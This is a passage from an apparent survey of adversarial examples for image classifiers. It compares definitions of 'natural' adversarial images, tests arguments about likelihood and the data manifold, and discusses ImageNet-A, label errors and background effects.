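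*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a formula like that of Song and colleagues, but adds that the images must "naturally arise in the real world and look realistic to humans". If taken literally, this condition excludes the paper's own images, which come from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. Lin and colleagues justify using them by assuming that a powerful generator approximates the set of natural-looking images, which replaces a condition about origin with one about appearance. Some of the images do not meet even the condition about appearance, since Lin and colleagues report that some were absurd and far from natural.

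Lin and colleagues also observe that their successful images show "covariate shifts" in colour, background, viewing angle, style and pose, and they count this variety as an advantage. So they apply the word "natural" to images they describe as shifted. Their definition does not require an image to match the intended label either. If the program draws something else when asked for broccoli, the image still qualifies as long as people and the classifier disagree about what it shows.

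The origin of an image can be hard to determine. An attacker can print an altered picture and photograph the print, and the new photograph is itself unedited. Meng and Chen still count it as adversarial because it did not come from the ordinary source of images for the task.

### The SCOOTER definition

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attack images on people, found earlier descriptions of unrestricted adversarial examples too vague. Their own definition starts with a picture $x$ from a source collection. The picture must have exactly one correct label, and the model must get it right. The attacker then transforms it into $x'$, using any transformation except one defined by a limit on the pixel norm. Write $h(x)$ for the label that people most often give to $x$, and $r(x)$ for the average of their ratings of how modified $x$ looks. The new image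 is an unrestricted adversarial example if

$$h(x')=h(x),$$

$$f(x')\neq h(x'),$$

$$|r(x')-r(x)|\leq\Delta.$$

People's most common label must stay the same, the model must give a different label, and the average ratings must differ by no more than a tolerance $\Delta$. The ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues set $\Delta$ to 0.2, based on how much the average ratings of real photographs varied.

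Under the requirements on the starting picture, an attack does not count if the model already got that picture wrong, or if the attack only moves the model from one acceptable label to another, as could happen with a photograph of a desk with a computer on it. The requirements also exclude images made from scratch, which Fazlija and colleagues leave out for simplicity. This rules out the generated images for which Song and colleagues wrote their definition of "unrestricted adversarial examples".

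The label condition doesn't require most people to agree on a label. If 40% of people call an image a cat, 35% call it an elephant and the rest say other things, "cat" is still the most common label. Brown and colleagues would almost certainly have to reject such an image.

The rating condition compares altered images with the source collection rather than with an ideal photograph. Fazlija and colleagues point out that many ImageNet pictures have low resolution, uneven lighting and other flaws that people today may find odd. An altered image with the same flaws matches its source. In their study, the real photographs averaged about 0.6 to 1.0, where the maximum was 2. The comparison also works for cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, which nobody expects to look like photographs. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, images also fail if people rate them as much more genuine than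 the originals.

In practice, Fazlija and colleagues compare average ratings over whole sets of images. Suppose that real photographs average 0.9, and that an attack produces 95 images with the same average and five that everyone rates −2. The average for the attack is

$$0.95\times 0.9+0.05\times(-2)=0.755,$$

which is within 0.2 of the real photographs, even though five of the images are obvious fakes. An attack can therefore meet the condition as a whole while some of its images plainly do not.

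When the standard for a natural image is tied to the source collection, few images that look unlike that collection can meet it. People would presumably rate a blue tree or a sketch as modified if it appeared among photographs. Some unusual images could still pass, because people rate whether an image shows signs of editing rather than how similar it is to the source. For example, a street scene with convincing snow added might pass even if the source collection contained no snow.

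Neither Song and colleagues' definition nor Brown and colleagues' mentions a source collection, so an image may differ from every training picture in setting or viewpoint as long as the human judges accept it. Under the bird-or-bicycle rules, the judges even decide whether strange colours are acceptable.

### Six hard cases

The table below applies five definitions, as written, to six images. It assumes the task is to classify photographs, the classifier gets all six images wrong, and the bird-or-bicycle rules extend to other objects. The cat with elephant skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), which compared 97 people with neural networks on the same pictures. The researchers put an elephant's texture on a cat's shape so that the two cues pointed to different answers.

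| Image | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Meng and Chen | Lin and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photograph of a cat in a rare pose | Yes | Yes, if the whole cat is visible and large enough | No | Yes | No |
| Photograph of a tree, recoloured blue | No | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph with faint adversarial noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
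| Realistic generated object | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cat with elephant skin | No | Unlikely | Yes | No | No |

Meng and Chen reserve the term for images that do not occur naturally, while Lin and colleagues reserve it for images that do, so their definitions give opposite answers in every row. Under the looser standard that Lin and colleagues apply to their own pictures, their answer for the generated object would change to "yes".

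None of the six images meets the SCOOTER definition. Nobody altered the cat in the rare pose, the faint noise is defined by a norm limit, and the generated object has no original. People would notice something wrong with the blue tree and the elephant-skinned cat, and the sketch either has no original or no longer looks like one. The dog with the repainted wall could meet the definition if the new colour fooled the model.

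Whether several of these images count as natural for Song and colleagues depends on whether one follows their text or their procedure. The blue tree, the sketch and the elephant-skinned cat fail under the text because they do not look realistic. But the procedure asks five workers to choose from a list of labels, and they would very likely click "tree" and "dog" for the first two, while a majority might well click "cat" for the third.

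The bird-or-bicycle rules can also exclude photographs of an animal in a rare pose. Hendrycks and colleagues show unedited photographs of a swimming alligator that classifiers took for a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Strict judges would have to reject these photographs because the water hides part of the alligator's body.

Part of the disagreement over whether an out-of-distribution adversarial image can be natural is therefore about definitions. Meng and Chen's answer is no, because they define adversarial images as ones that do not occur naturally. Hendrycks and colleagues' answer is almost guaranteed to be yes, because they start with unedited photographs and change the distribution by picking out the ones that fool a classifier. Under Song and colleagues' definition, researchers have to show the images to people to find out. Two researchers could agree that everyone recognises the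 blue tree as a tree and can see that somebody has recoloured it, and still disagree about whether to call it natural.

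## The argument that an out-of-distribution image cannot look natural

A short argument seems to rule out natural-looking adversarial images from outside the training distribution:

1. Natural images are those that are likely under the distribution of natural images.
2. A classifier's training set is a fair sample of that distribution.
3. Adversarial images are unlikely under the training distribution.
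4. Therefore adversarial images are not natural.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The argument also holds in the extreme case. Almost all possible arrays of pixels are coloured static, which cameras practically never produce and nobody would call a natural image.

If "out-of-distribution" means "very unlikely under the training distribution", premise 3 is true by definition for the images in question, and the argument depends on the other two premises. If it means only that a set of images has unusual statistics, premise 3 can be false. For example, the misclassified upside-down cats had unusual statistics as a set, but each image came from the original data.

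### Probability and realism

*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) uses coin tosses to show why probability is a poor measure of realism. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. It is about seven times as probable as any particular sequence with 500 heads and 500 tails, but anyone who saw 1,000 heads in a row would suspect a bug.

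Counting the heads would catch this bug, but it would miss a program that strictly alternated heads and tails. A test for alternation would catch that program, but adding a test for every possible pattern would reject every sequence, because each sequence exactly matches some pattern and each exact pattern is extremely improbable.

A common fix is to require a typical probability instead of a high one, but unrealistic samples can meet this requirement too. The reasoning is that long random sequences nearly always have a probability close to a predictable value, so a realistic sequence should too. With a fair coin, however, all sequences of 1,000 tosses have the same probability, $2^{-1000}$, so 1,000 heads is as typical as any other result. In Theis's similar example for images, the pixels are independent and follow a bell curve. Realistic samples then look like static, but adjusting a photograph's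 contrast is enough to make it "typical".

Theis traces both failures to the same mistake. These measures assume that the image came from the distribution and calculate how probable it is, when the aim is to find out whether it came from there. Theis proposes a "universal critic" instead:

$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of the image and $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses, the first term is 1,000. An ordinary sequence has no pattern, so the shortest program has to list every toss. That makes $K$ about 1,000 too, and the score is near zero. A very short program can print 1,000 heads, so that sequence scores close to 1,000 and counts as unrealistic. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, so the formula can't be used directly, but it serves as a standard for judging practical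 measures.

Theis hopes that people's judgments will agree with this ideal observer's because both face a similar task, but they can disagree. Lowering every odd pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by one makes all 3,072 values even. If odd and even values are about equally common in real photographs, the shortest program for the altered image is about 3,072 bits shorter, while the image's probability hardly changes. The critic's score therefore rises by about 3,072, which is overwhelming evidence of tampering. People would see no difference, because no value has moved by more than 1/255 of the range.

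### What generative models rate as likely

Coins are simple, and what is true of them might not be true of photographs. Researchers can check this with generative models, which learn the distribution of their training images. Some of these models estimate an image's likelihood, which is roughly how probable the image is under that distribution.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers let a model run normally up to a chosen point and then steered it towards high likelihood. With a CIFAR-10 model, they compared the steered image at each noise level with 512 ordinary samples, and none of the samples had a higher likelihood. The steered images were blank, cartoon-like or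 blurry, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began. They did not look like photographs, even though the training data contained no cartoons.

In another experiment, they blurred photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images with seven levels of blur, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by its compressed file size. The wide range of blur probably accounts for part of that figure. Still, the models assigned higher likelihoods to simple pictures than to detailed ones, even though real photographs are full of detail.

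A blank image can have the highest probability density under a model that practically never produces it. For example, if 3,072 independent values each follow a standard bell curve centred on zero, the density is highest where every value is zero, at about $10^{667}$ times the density of a typical sample. But samples practically never land near that point, because there are vastly more ways for the values to be spread out than for all of them to be close to zero.

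Likelihood also fails to separate photographs from other kinds of picture. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022), a model that computes exact likelihoods assigned very high likelihoods to sketches and artistic renditions, although its training data contained few such images. Karczewski and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave out-of-distribution images higher likelihoods than the training data, and in which pasting a grey patch onto a picture raised its likelihood.

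The best defence of premise 1 is that these models have learned the wrong probabilities. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) supports this by showing that a diffusion-type model can learn where the data lie much more easily than how probability varies among them, and that a model that has learned where the data lie may still assign almost arbitrary probabilities. However, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained two networks on separate sets of images and got nearly identical probabilities from both. The estimates therefore do not depend on which images a network saw, although both networks could share the same error. They also found that probability varies greatly with what an image shows, so natural images do not share one typical value. Better models would not answer Theis's objection, because the probabilities in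 the coin examples are exactly right.

### The training set as a sample of natural images

Premise 2 treats the training distribution and the distribution of natural images as the same thing. But Theis points out that realism depends on which distribution one means. A handwritten digit from MNIST is realistic as an MNIST digit but not as a photograph of the world. CIFAR-10 contains tiny images from only ten classes, so most photographs people take show nothing from those classes.

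Even an unbiased sample would miss many natural images. If one natural photograph in a million shows a cat in some unusual pose, a random training set the size of CIFAR-10's, which has 50,000 images, has a 95% chance of containing no example. A classifier may never have learned to handle that pose, while people would find the photograph ordinary. Such gaps are common enough that ImageNet-A could be built by searching for unmodified photographs that fool classifiers.

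Larger training sets shrink these gaps but do not close them. A defender of the argument could instead define "natural" relative to the task, so that a snowy street is unnatural for a classifier trained on summer photographs. That would make premise 2 true, but the conclusion would no longer be about how images look to people.

### PixelDefend's low-probability finding

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) provided the best-known early evidence for premise 3 in *PixelDefend*. They proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie in low-probability regions of the training distribution, where classifiers had few training examples. To test this, they trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to an image's pixels gives the likelihood of the whole image.

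They attacked a network that got 92% of test images right, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. PixelCNN typically gave the attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than those of ordinary images, although it had no information about the attacks or the network. The team then ranked each image's likelihood against those of the training images. For instance, if 499 of the 50,000 training images are no more likely than a new image, the new image gets a p-value of $500/50{,}001$, or about 1%. Attacked images tended to get low p-values, while the p-values of ordinary test images were spread almost evenly, as expected for images from the training distribution.

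Random noise within the same limit also pushed images out of the training distribution but fooled the network far less, so low likelihood alone does not explain why attacks succeed. As a defence, the team moved each image towards a more probable one nearby before classifying it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon showed that a better attack could defeat this method almost completely.

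PixelDefend's result supports premise 3 but gives a counterexample to the argument as a whole. The attacked images were unlikely, yet people could barely perceive the changes. A photograph that looks natural will almost always still look natural after a barely visible change.

The finding also does not apply to every kind of attack. If blurring a photograph made a classifier mislabel it, the blurred image would be adversarial, and the models that Karczewski and colleagues tested would assign it a higher likelihood than the original.

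### The data manifold

Many researchers state premise 3 in terms of geometry instead of probability. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to specify any point on the sheet. Mathematicians call a smooth surface of this kind a manifold, and the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it is its dimension. Real images are thought to lie near a similar surface in the space of all pixel arrays, called the data manifold.

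*Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) gives the usual reason for expecting natural images to lie near a low-dimensional surface. A natural scene can vary in a limited number of meaningful ways, such as the positions of the objects and the direction of the light, and its individual pixels cannot vary freely. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites a finding that patches of three by three pixels, which have nine values each, concentrate around a two-dimensional surface.

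Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of whole images vary with the method. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) apply three standard techniques to CIFAR-10 and get 9, 28 and 32, all far below the 3,072 values in each image.

A single thin sheet is probably too simple a model of the data. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) allows the surface to have some thickness and real data to lie on several separate pieces with different dimensions. Guth and colleagues found that the dimension around an image varies substantially with the image's content, which they present as evidence against the usual assumption that the data has low-dimensional support.

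Thickness matters because even a tiny change can move an image off an infinitely thin surface. In most handwritten-digit images, the background pixels near the edge are always black. Turning one of them very slightly grey produces an image that the original data could never contain, so it is out-of-distribution in the strictest sense. People would still read the same digit and probably wouldn't notice the grey pixel.

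Haldar and colleagues use this geometry to define their terms, calling attacks that stay on the manifold "natural" and attacks that leave it "unnatural", which fits the argument's conclusion. But their "natural" attacks are the ones people can perceive, and the researchers expect these attacks to mislead people as well. In their example of an "unnatural" attack, faint changes to the background of a handwritten 5 make a network classify it as a 3, while a person can still read the 5.

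They also proved that, for simple two-layer networks, the more directions point away from the manifold, the smaller the change an attacker needs. The training images constrain how a network responds to changes along the manifold, but not to changes in these other directions. For attacks measured by the largest change to any pixel, the required change shrinks towards zero as the number of these directions grows.

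### Adversarial examples on the manifold

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. Nobody knows the exact manifold of photographs, so the researchers built a dataset whose manifold they knew. A program generated the images by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For any altered image, the researchers could search for the closest image the program could produce.

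For standard attacks, the closest image on the manifold was almost always the original letter. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly equal to the full size of the change, which means the attack had moved the image almost straight off the manifold. The same pattern appeared for handwritten characters, with each image's 50 nearest neighbours used as a rough stand-in for the manifold.

They also made adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. For each class, they trained an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. An attack then has three steps. The encoder converts the image $x$ into a code $z$. An algorithm searches for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

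$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty\leq\eta.$$

Finally, the decoder turns $z+\zeta$ into the adversarial image. Because the decoder has learned only one class, the result should still belong to that class. Stutz and colleagues relied on this assumption instead of asking people to label the images.

On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Standard attacks added what looked like random noise, while on-manifold attacks removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. The results depended on the quality of the decoder. For photographs of celebrities' faces, most of the on-manifold images were not very realistic.

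Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. On-manifold attacks succeeded less often as test error fell, and they concluded that resisting these attacks is essentially the same as generalising well to new images. More training data did little to reduce the success of standard attacks unless they used adversarial training. They therefore argue that accuracy and robustness do not have to conflict, although adversarially trained networks needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

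These results show that premise 3 does not always hold, because some adversarial images are fairly likely under the training distribution. But on-manifold examples are out-of-distribution only in the weak sense that any set of images selected for causing errors has unusual statistics, so they cannot show that a very improbable image can look natural. Standard attacks are better evidence for that, because they produce images off the manifold in which people still see the same object.

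### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, offer an explanation of why standard attacks leave the manifold. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in pixel space where its answer switches from one label to another. In their model, training first pulls this boundary close to the whole image manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes, for example, below the pictures of cats and above the pictures of guacamole.

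The quickest way to change the classifier's answer is then to move a cat picture a tiny distance straight down through the dimple. The image enters a region of what Shamir and colleagues call "pseudo-images", which the network labels guacamole although they do not look like it. It does not move towards real pictures of guacamole, which are far away along the manifold.

To test the idea, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them, and split each adversarial change into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The on-manifold parts were small but meaningful. In a handwritten 8 that the network took for a 2, this part darkened segments of the loops, as if to open them. In a picture of a plane that the network took for a ship, it tinted the grass blue like the sea. The off-manifold parts looked like noise, but on their own they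 were almost enough to change the network's answer, while the on-manifold parts barely affected it.

Attacks that could move only off the manifold needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks, while those that could move only along it needed much larger changes. On ImageNet, whose images are much bigger, even the on-manifold changes were too small for people to notice.

When an attacker adds an off-manifold change to a photograph at its actual strength, the result still looks like the photograph. Shamir and colleagues found that these changes look like noise, but they had to amplify them to make them visible, so the finding doesn't show that off-manifold images look unnatural. On-manifold changes can do more to make the original label wrong, because they make the picture look more like the target class. A large enough one would turn a plane into a ship, and the classifier's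 new answer would then be correct.

### Stronger on-manifold attacks

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares standard pixel attacks with attacks that search a generative model's codes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

| Images | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
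| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Adversarial training on pixel attacks protected networks well against further pixel attacks but little against changes to the codes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger, and their figures support this for adversarially trained networks. But for networks with standard training, the pixel attack did more damage on MNIST and slightly more on ImageNet.

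The two attacks also had different limits. A small change to a code can change many pixels by a large amount, and Xiao and colleagues chose the limit on the codes based on the quality of the generated pictures. They relied on the generator to preserve the label, as Stutz and colleagues had, so some of the classifiers' mistakes could be on images that people would also label differently.

Training on both kinds of attack helped. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way reached 49.77% accuracy under the pixel attack and 28.54% under the code attack.

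Some researchers define "manifold" in a way that makes it useless for the argument. Bar Tal, Haviv and Bermano (2023), in *OMG-ATTACK*, define the manifold of a class as every image that a perfect classifier would assign to it. Under this definition, any picture that is plainly of a tree is on the tree manifold, even if the tree is blue and blue trees are rare in the training data. In practice, they trained a network to tell altered images from originals and penalised their attack whenever the network detected it. This tests statistical resemblance, and an obviously blue tree would probably fail. An argument that shifts between using "off the manifold" to mean "improbable" and using it to mean "showing nothing recognisable" proves nothing about images that are improbable but recognisable.

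### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues, in their work from March 2026, measured the images that a network accepts instead of the images in a dataset. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as every input that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values. To take a sample, Salvatore and colleagues started with an image of random noise. An algorithm repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that most increased the network's confidence in a class such as "cat", and moved any value that left the valid range back into it. The search stopped when the confidence passed 90%. They collected up to a million such images and estimated their dimension in two ways.

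The participation ratio measures how many directions contribute substantially to the variation among the images. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, the ratio is

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is $144/102$, or about 1.4, because one direction accounts for most of the variance.

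The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each image's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a surface of dimension $d$, the second distance is more than $\mu$ times the first with probability $\mu^{-d}$, so it is more than double in a quarter of cases in two dimensions and in about one in a million in 20 dimensions. When the dimension is high, the method underestimates it unless given an enormous number of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their results for networks as lower bounds.

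For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. The dataset's own photographs of each class scored about 10 and 20 on these two measures. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs.

CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text on a huge collection of both, gave similar results. Its perceptual manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" had about the same dimension as its manifold for a string of random letters, and samples from both manifolds looked like noise.

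Salvatore and colleagues use these numbers to explain adversarial examples. If the region a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to it. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid goes from low-dimensional to full-dimensional. The expected squared distance between two random points is about 512.

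They tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. More robust networks did have perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and further from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a neighbour estimate of about 150. Most samples still looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In one network, the recognisable horse, dog and deer came from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. These results are correlations, and robust training may change other things that matter more than dimension.

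The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the sampling method. The search begins with random noise, and a tiny change is enough to make a non-robust network confident, so the final images are still almost entirely noise. A million images of pure noise would have an estimated participation ratio of about 3,063. The result shows that an image the network confidently classifies as a cat lies very close to practically any noise image. It reveals much less about the shape of the rest of the region.

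### The noisy cat

The figures for natural images come from photographs in datasets, but people can recognise cats in many other pictures. Salvatore and colleagues define the human side of the comparison as the natural images that people would confidently assign to a class. That excludes sketches, pictures in strange colours, and most images with a little random noise that still clearly show a cat, unless "natural" is stretched to include the noisy ones.

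Light noise can vary a CIFAR-10 photograph in all 3,072 directions, for example by moving each value up or down by as many as 8 of the 255 steps. Leaving aside values near the ends of the range, a single photograph has $17^{3072}$ such variants, or about $10^{3780}$, and people would presumably see the same thing in nearly all of them. If "dimension" is used strictly, to mean the number of directions in which an image can vary, the set of images that people call cats therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions, as the network's region appears to.

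This noise would hardly change the participation ratio, which depends on how much the images vary in each direction. If pixel values in cat photographs have a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and the photographs have a participation ratio of 10, adding light noise to all of them raises the ratio only to about 10.1. Even noise as strong as the variation among the photographs would raise it only to about 40. Counting noisy photographs would therefore still leave a large gap between people and networks on this measure. Sketches, cartoons and recoloured pictures might raise the human figure further. To find out by how much, researchers would have to sample from everything people confidently call a cat, as Salvatore and colleagues did for networks.

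Their results support a weaker version of the original argument. When an attacker starts from random noise and optimizes only for a standard network's confidence, the image will almost certainly look like static, so most images of this kind are both out-of-distribution and unnatural. But the original argument covers every adversarial image, so a single lightly noised photograph of a cat that a classifier gets wrong refutes it. Song and colleagues found that noise of this strength pushes photographs out of the training distribution, yet to most people the picture would look like an ordinary snapshot taken in poor light.

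## Unmodified photographs that fool image models

A lightly noised photograph is enough to refute the claim that no adversarial image looks natural. Unaltered photographs are more direct evidence because they contain no edit for people to notice. The remaining questions are whether people can tell what these photographs show and in what sense the photographs lie outside the training distribution. The best-known collection is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues assembled in 2019 along with a companion set, ImageNet-O.

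### Building ImageNet-A

The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and some, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, are so similar that confusing them is a minor error. Hendrycks and colleagues kept 200 classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes such as snow leopards, products that have changed a lot since 2012, such as iPods, and classes that often appear in the background, such as valleys.

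The researchers then downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users upload and label pictures of wildlife. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, turned up far too often among the survivors, so a second filter let each confusion appear at most 15 times. Graduate students who had memorised the classes went through the resulting shortlist by hand. They kept photographs that were clear, of good quality and showed only one of the classes. The finished set has 7,500 photographs. The numbers for dragonflies show how much each step removed:

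| Stage | Dragonfly photographs | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| Left after the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| Left after limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

With more time, the students could have chosen hundreds more dragonfly photographs from the shortlist. So at least three in every thousand of the downloaded photographs were probably clear pictures that ResNet-50 got badly wrong.

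### Distance from ImageNet

The Fréchet distance (FID) between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set is 50.40, compared with 0.99 between ImageNet's own validation and test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people still classify about 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly. DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, gets about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on ImageNet's own photographs of the same classes. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the ImageNet-A photographs are far from the training data, easy for people and almost impossible for a classifier.

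The figure of 50 probably exaggerates how strange the photographs are. It is computed from the features of Inception, a network trained to recognize ImageNet's classes. If Inception misclassifies a dragonfly much as ResNet-50 did, its features shift for that reason alone, so the distance partly measures the failure that got the photograph selected. The estimate also runs high for small sets like this one, which has 7,500 images. But the distributions do differ, since a random sample of ImageNet-like photographs would not lower a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 2%.

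It is harder to tell whether any single photograph is improbable. The ResNet-50 filter kept 11% of the dragonfly photographs, so it could have made any kind of picture at most about nine times as common as it was among the downloads. For example, a pose that appeared in half of the surviving photographs must have appeared in at least one in twenty of the downloads. However, iNaturalist's dragonflies may differ from ImageNet's even before filtering, because ImageNet's test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. A small dragonfly among reeds could be common on iNaturalist but rare in ImageNet.

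### Failures without hand selection

People chose the photographs for clarity, so it is not surprising that people can recognize what they show. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examines failures without that selection. It collects every image a classifier gets wrong and checks the labels, using 103 classifiers and the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

The check was possible because Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had relabelled all these images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. One photograph labelled "pier", for example, shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A classifier that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong, and anyone collecting failures will include the photograph as a hard one.

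Guo found that many apparent classifier errors were labelling errors. A single ResNet-50 got about a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Of the 1,892 images that 66 classifiers all got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. Only 204 of the 1,892 had a correct label, showed a single labelled object and got no correct answer from any classifier. Those 204 are still interesting because they come from ImageNet itself, but most of the shared failures don't show a weakness in the classifiers.

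Hand selection for ImageNet-A seems to have removed most of this problem. When Guo applied the ImageNet-A filter to validation images without human review, 24% of the surviving images had wrong labels. In the released ImageNet-A, one annotator working without seeing the labels found about 10% wrong, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%. That is close to ImageNet's overall rate.

ImageNet-A shows that such images exist even though its photographs were chosen for clarity, because one good example would be enough. But because of that selection, the 90% figure cannot be used to estimate how often people can recognize what is in the photographs that classifiers get wrong.

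### How well people do

The 90% is the estimated score of the team's own graduate students, who had memorized the 200 classes. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, someone who identified every photograph correctly would also score about 90%, so the students may have been close to the highest score that correct answers could earn.

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) trained four adults from outside the original project on 600 ordinary photographs from the 200 classes, then required them to get 90% right on 200 more. Two failed. The other two labelled 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus, a set of 3,286 ImageNet-A pictures that ResNet-50 still got wrong after Li and colleagues cropped out excess background. They scored 79.5% and 76.7%, compared with 49.6% for the best network tested on the full set.

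Choosing among 200 classes is hard for people even with ordinary photographs, on which half of the volunteers missed the pass mark. Someone can see an insect clearly and still pick the wrong insect, so these scores, though lower than 90%, do not mean that a fifth of the photographs were unreadable. At least one of the two people was right on 92% of the photographs, which suggests that nearly all of them contained enough information for a person to identify the subject. The figures are rough because they come from only two people. Both experiments measured only naming, not whether the photographs looked natural.

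### Backgrounds and small objects

Li and colleagues suspected that many of the errors had little to do with the objects. ImageNet's stingrays are mostly in water, while some of ImageNet-A's are on a shore or in the air. Foxes in ImageNet-A are often tiny figures in a large landscape. The team mapped which regions of 100 random ImageNet-A photographs most influenced a network's answers. The network got six right. In about 70% of its errors, the influential region did not overlap the object. In one case, the ground around a stingray led it to answer "volcano".

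They then tried to take the background away. An object detector, which locates objects before naming them, raised the accuracy of one network from 7.4% to 22.3% at the same image size. Ten volunteers also cropped the photographs by hand, and accuracy rose for every network tested:

| Network | Full photograph | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
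| EfficientNet-B7 with extra adversarial training | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Part of the gain comes from size, because enlarging a crop to fill the frame also enlarges the object. When Li and colleagues kept the objects at roughly their original size, ResNet-50 reached 16.9% instead of 25.2%. Its starting score of zero is also misleading, because the photographs were chosen for the set because ResNet-50 failed on them, so any change could only raise its score. The gains for the other networks are better evidence that backgrounds matter.

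Backgrounds therefore explain a good part of the failures, though even the best network still misclassified 40% of the cropped photographs. This affects the explanation for the classifiers' errors more than the status of the photographs. A photograph of a stingray on a beach is a clear example of covariate shift, because the setting is unusual but the correct label is still "stingray". Few people would find the picture unnatural.

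The complaint that some objects are too small is more justified. In about 13% of the cropped set, the object was at most 28 pixels across after the photograph was shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ResNet-50. A person looking at the full-size photograph sees much more detail, so the gap between people and networks on these pictures may come partly from resolution. Li and colleagues add that people cannot recognise many tiny objects either.

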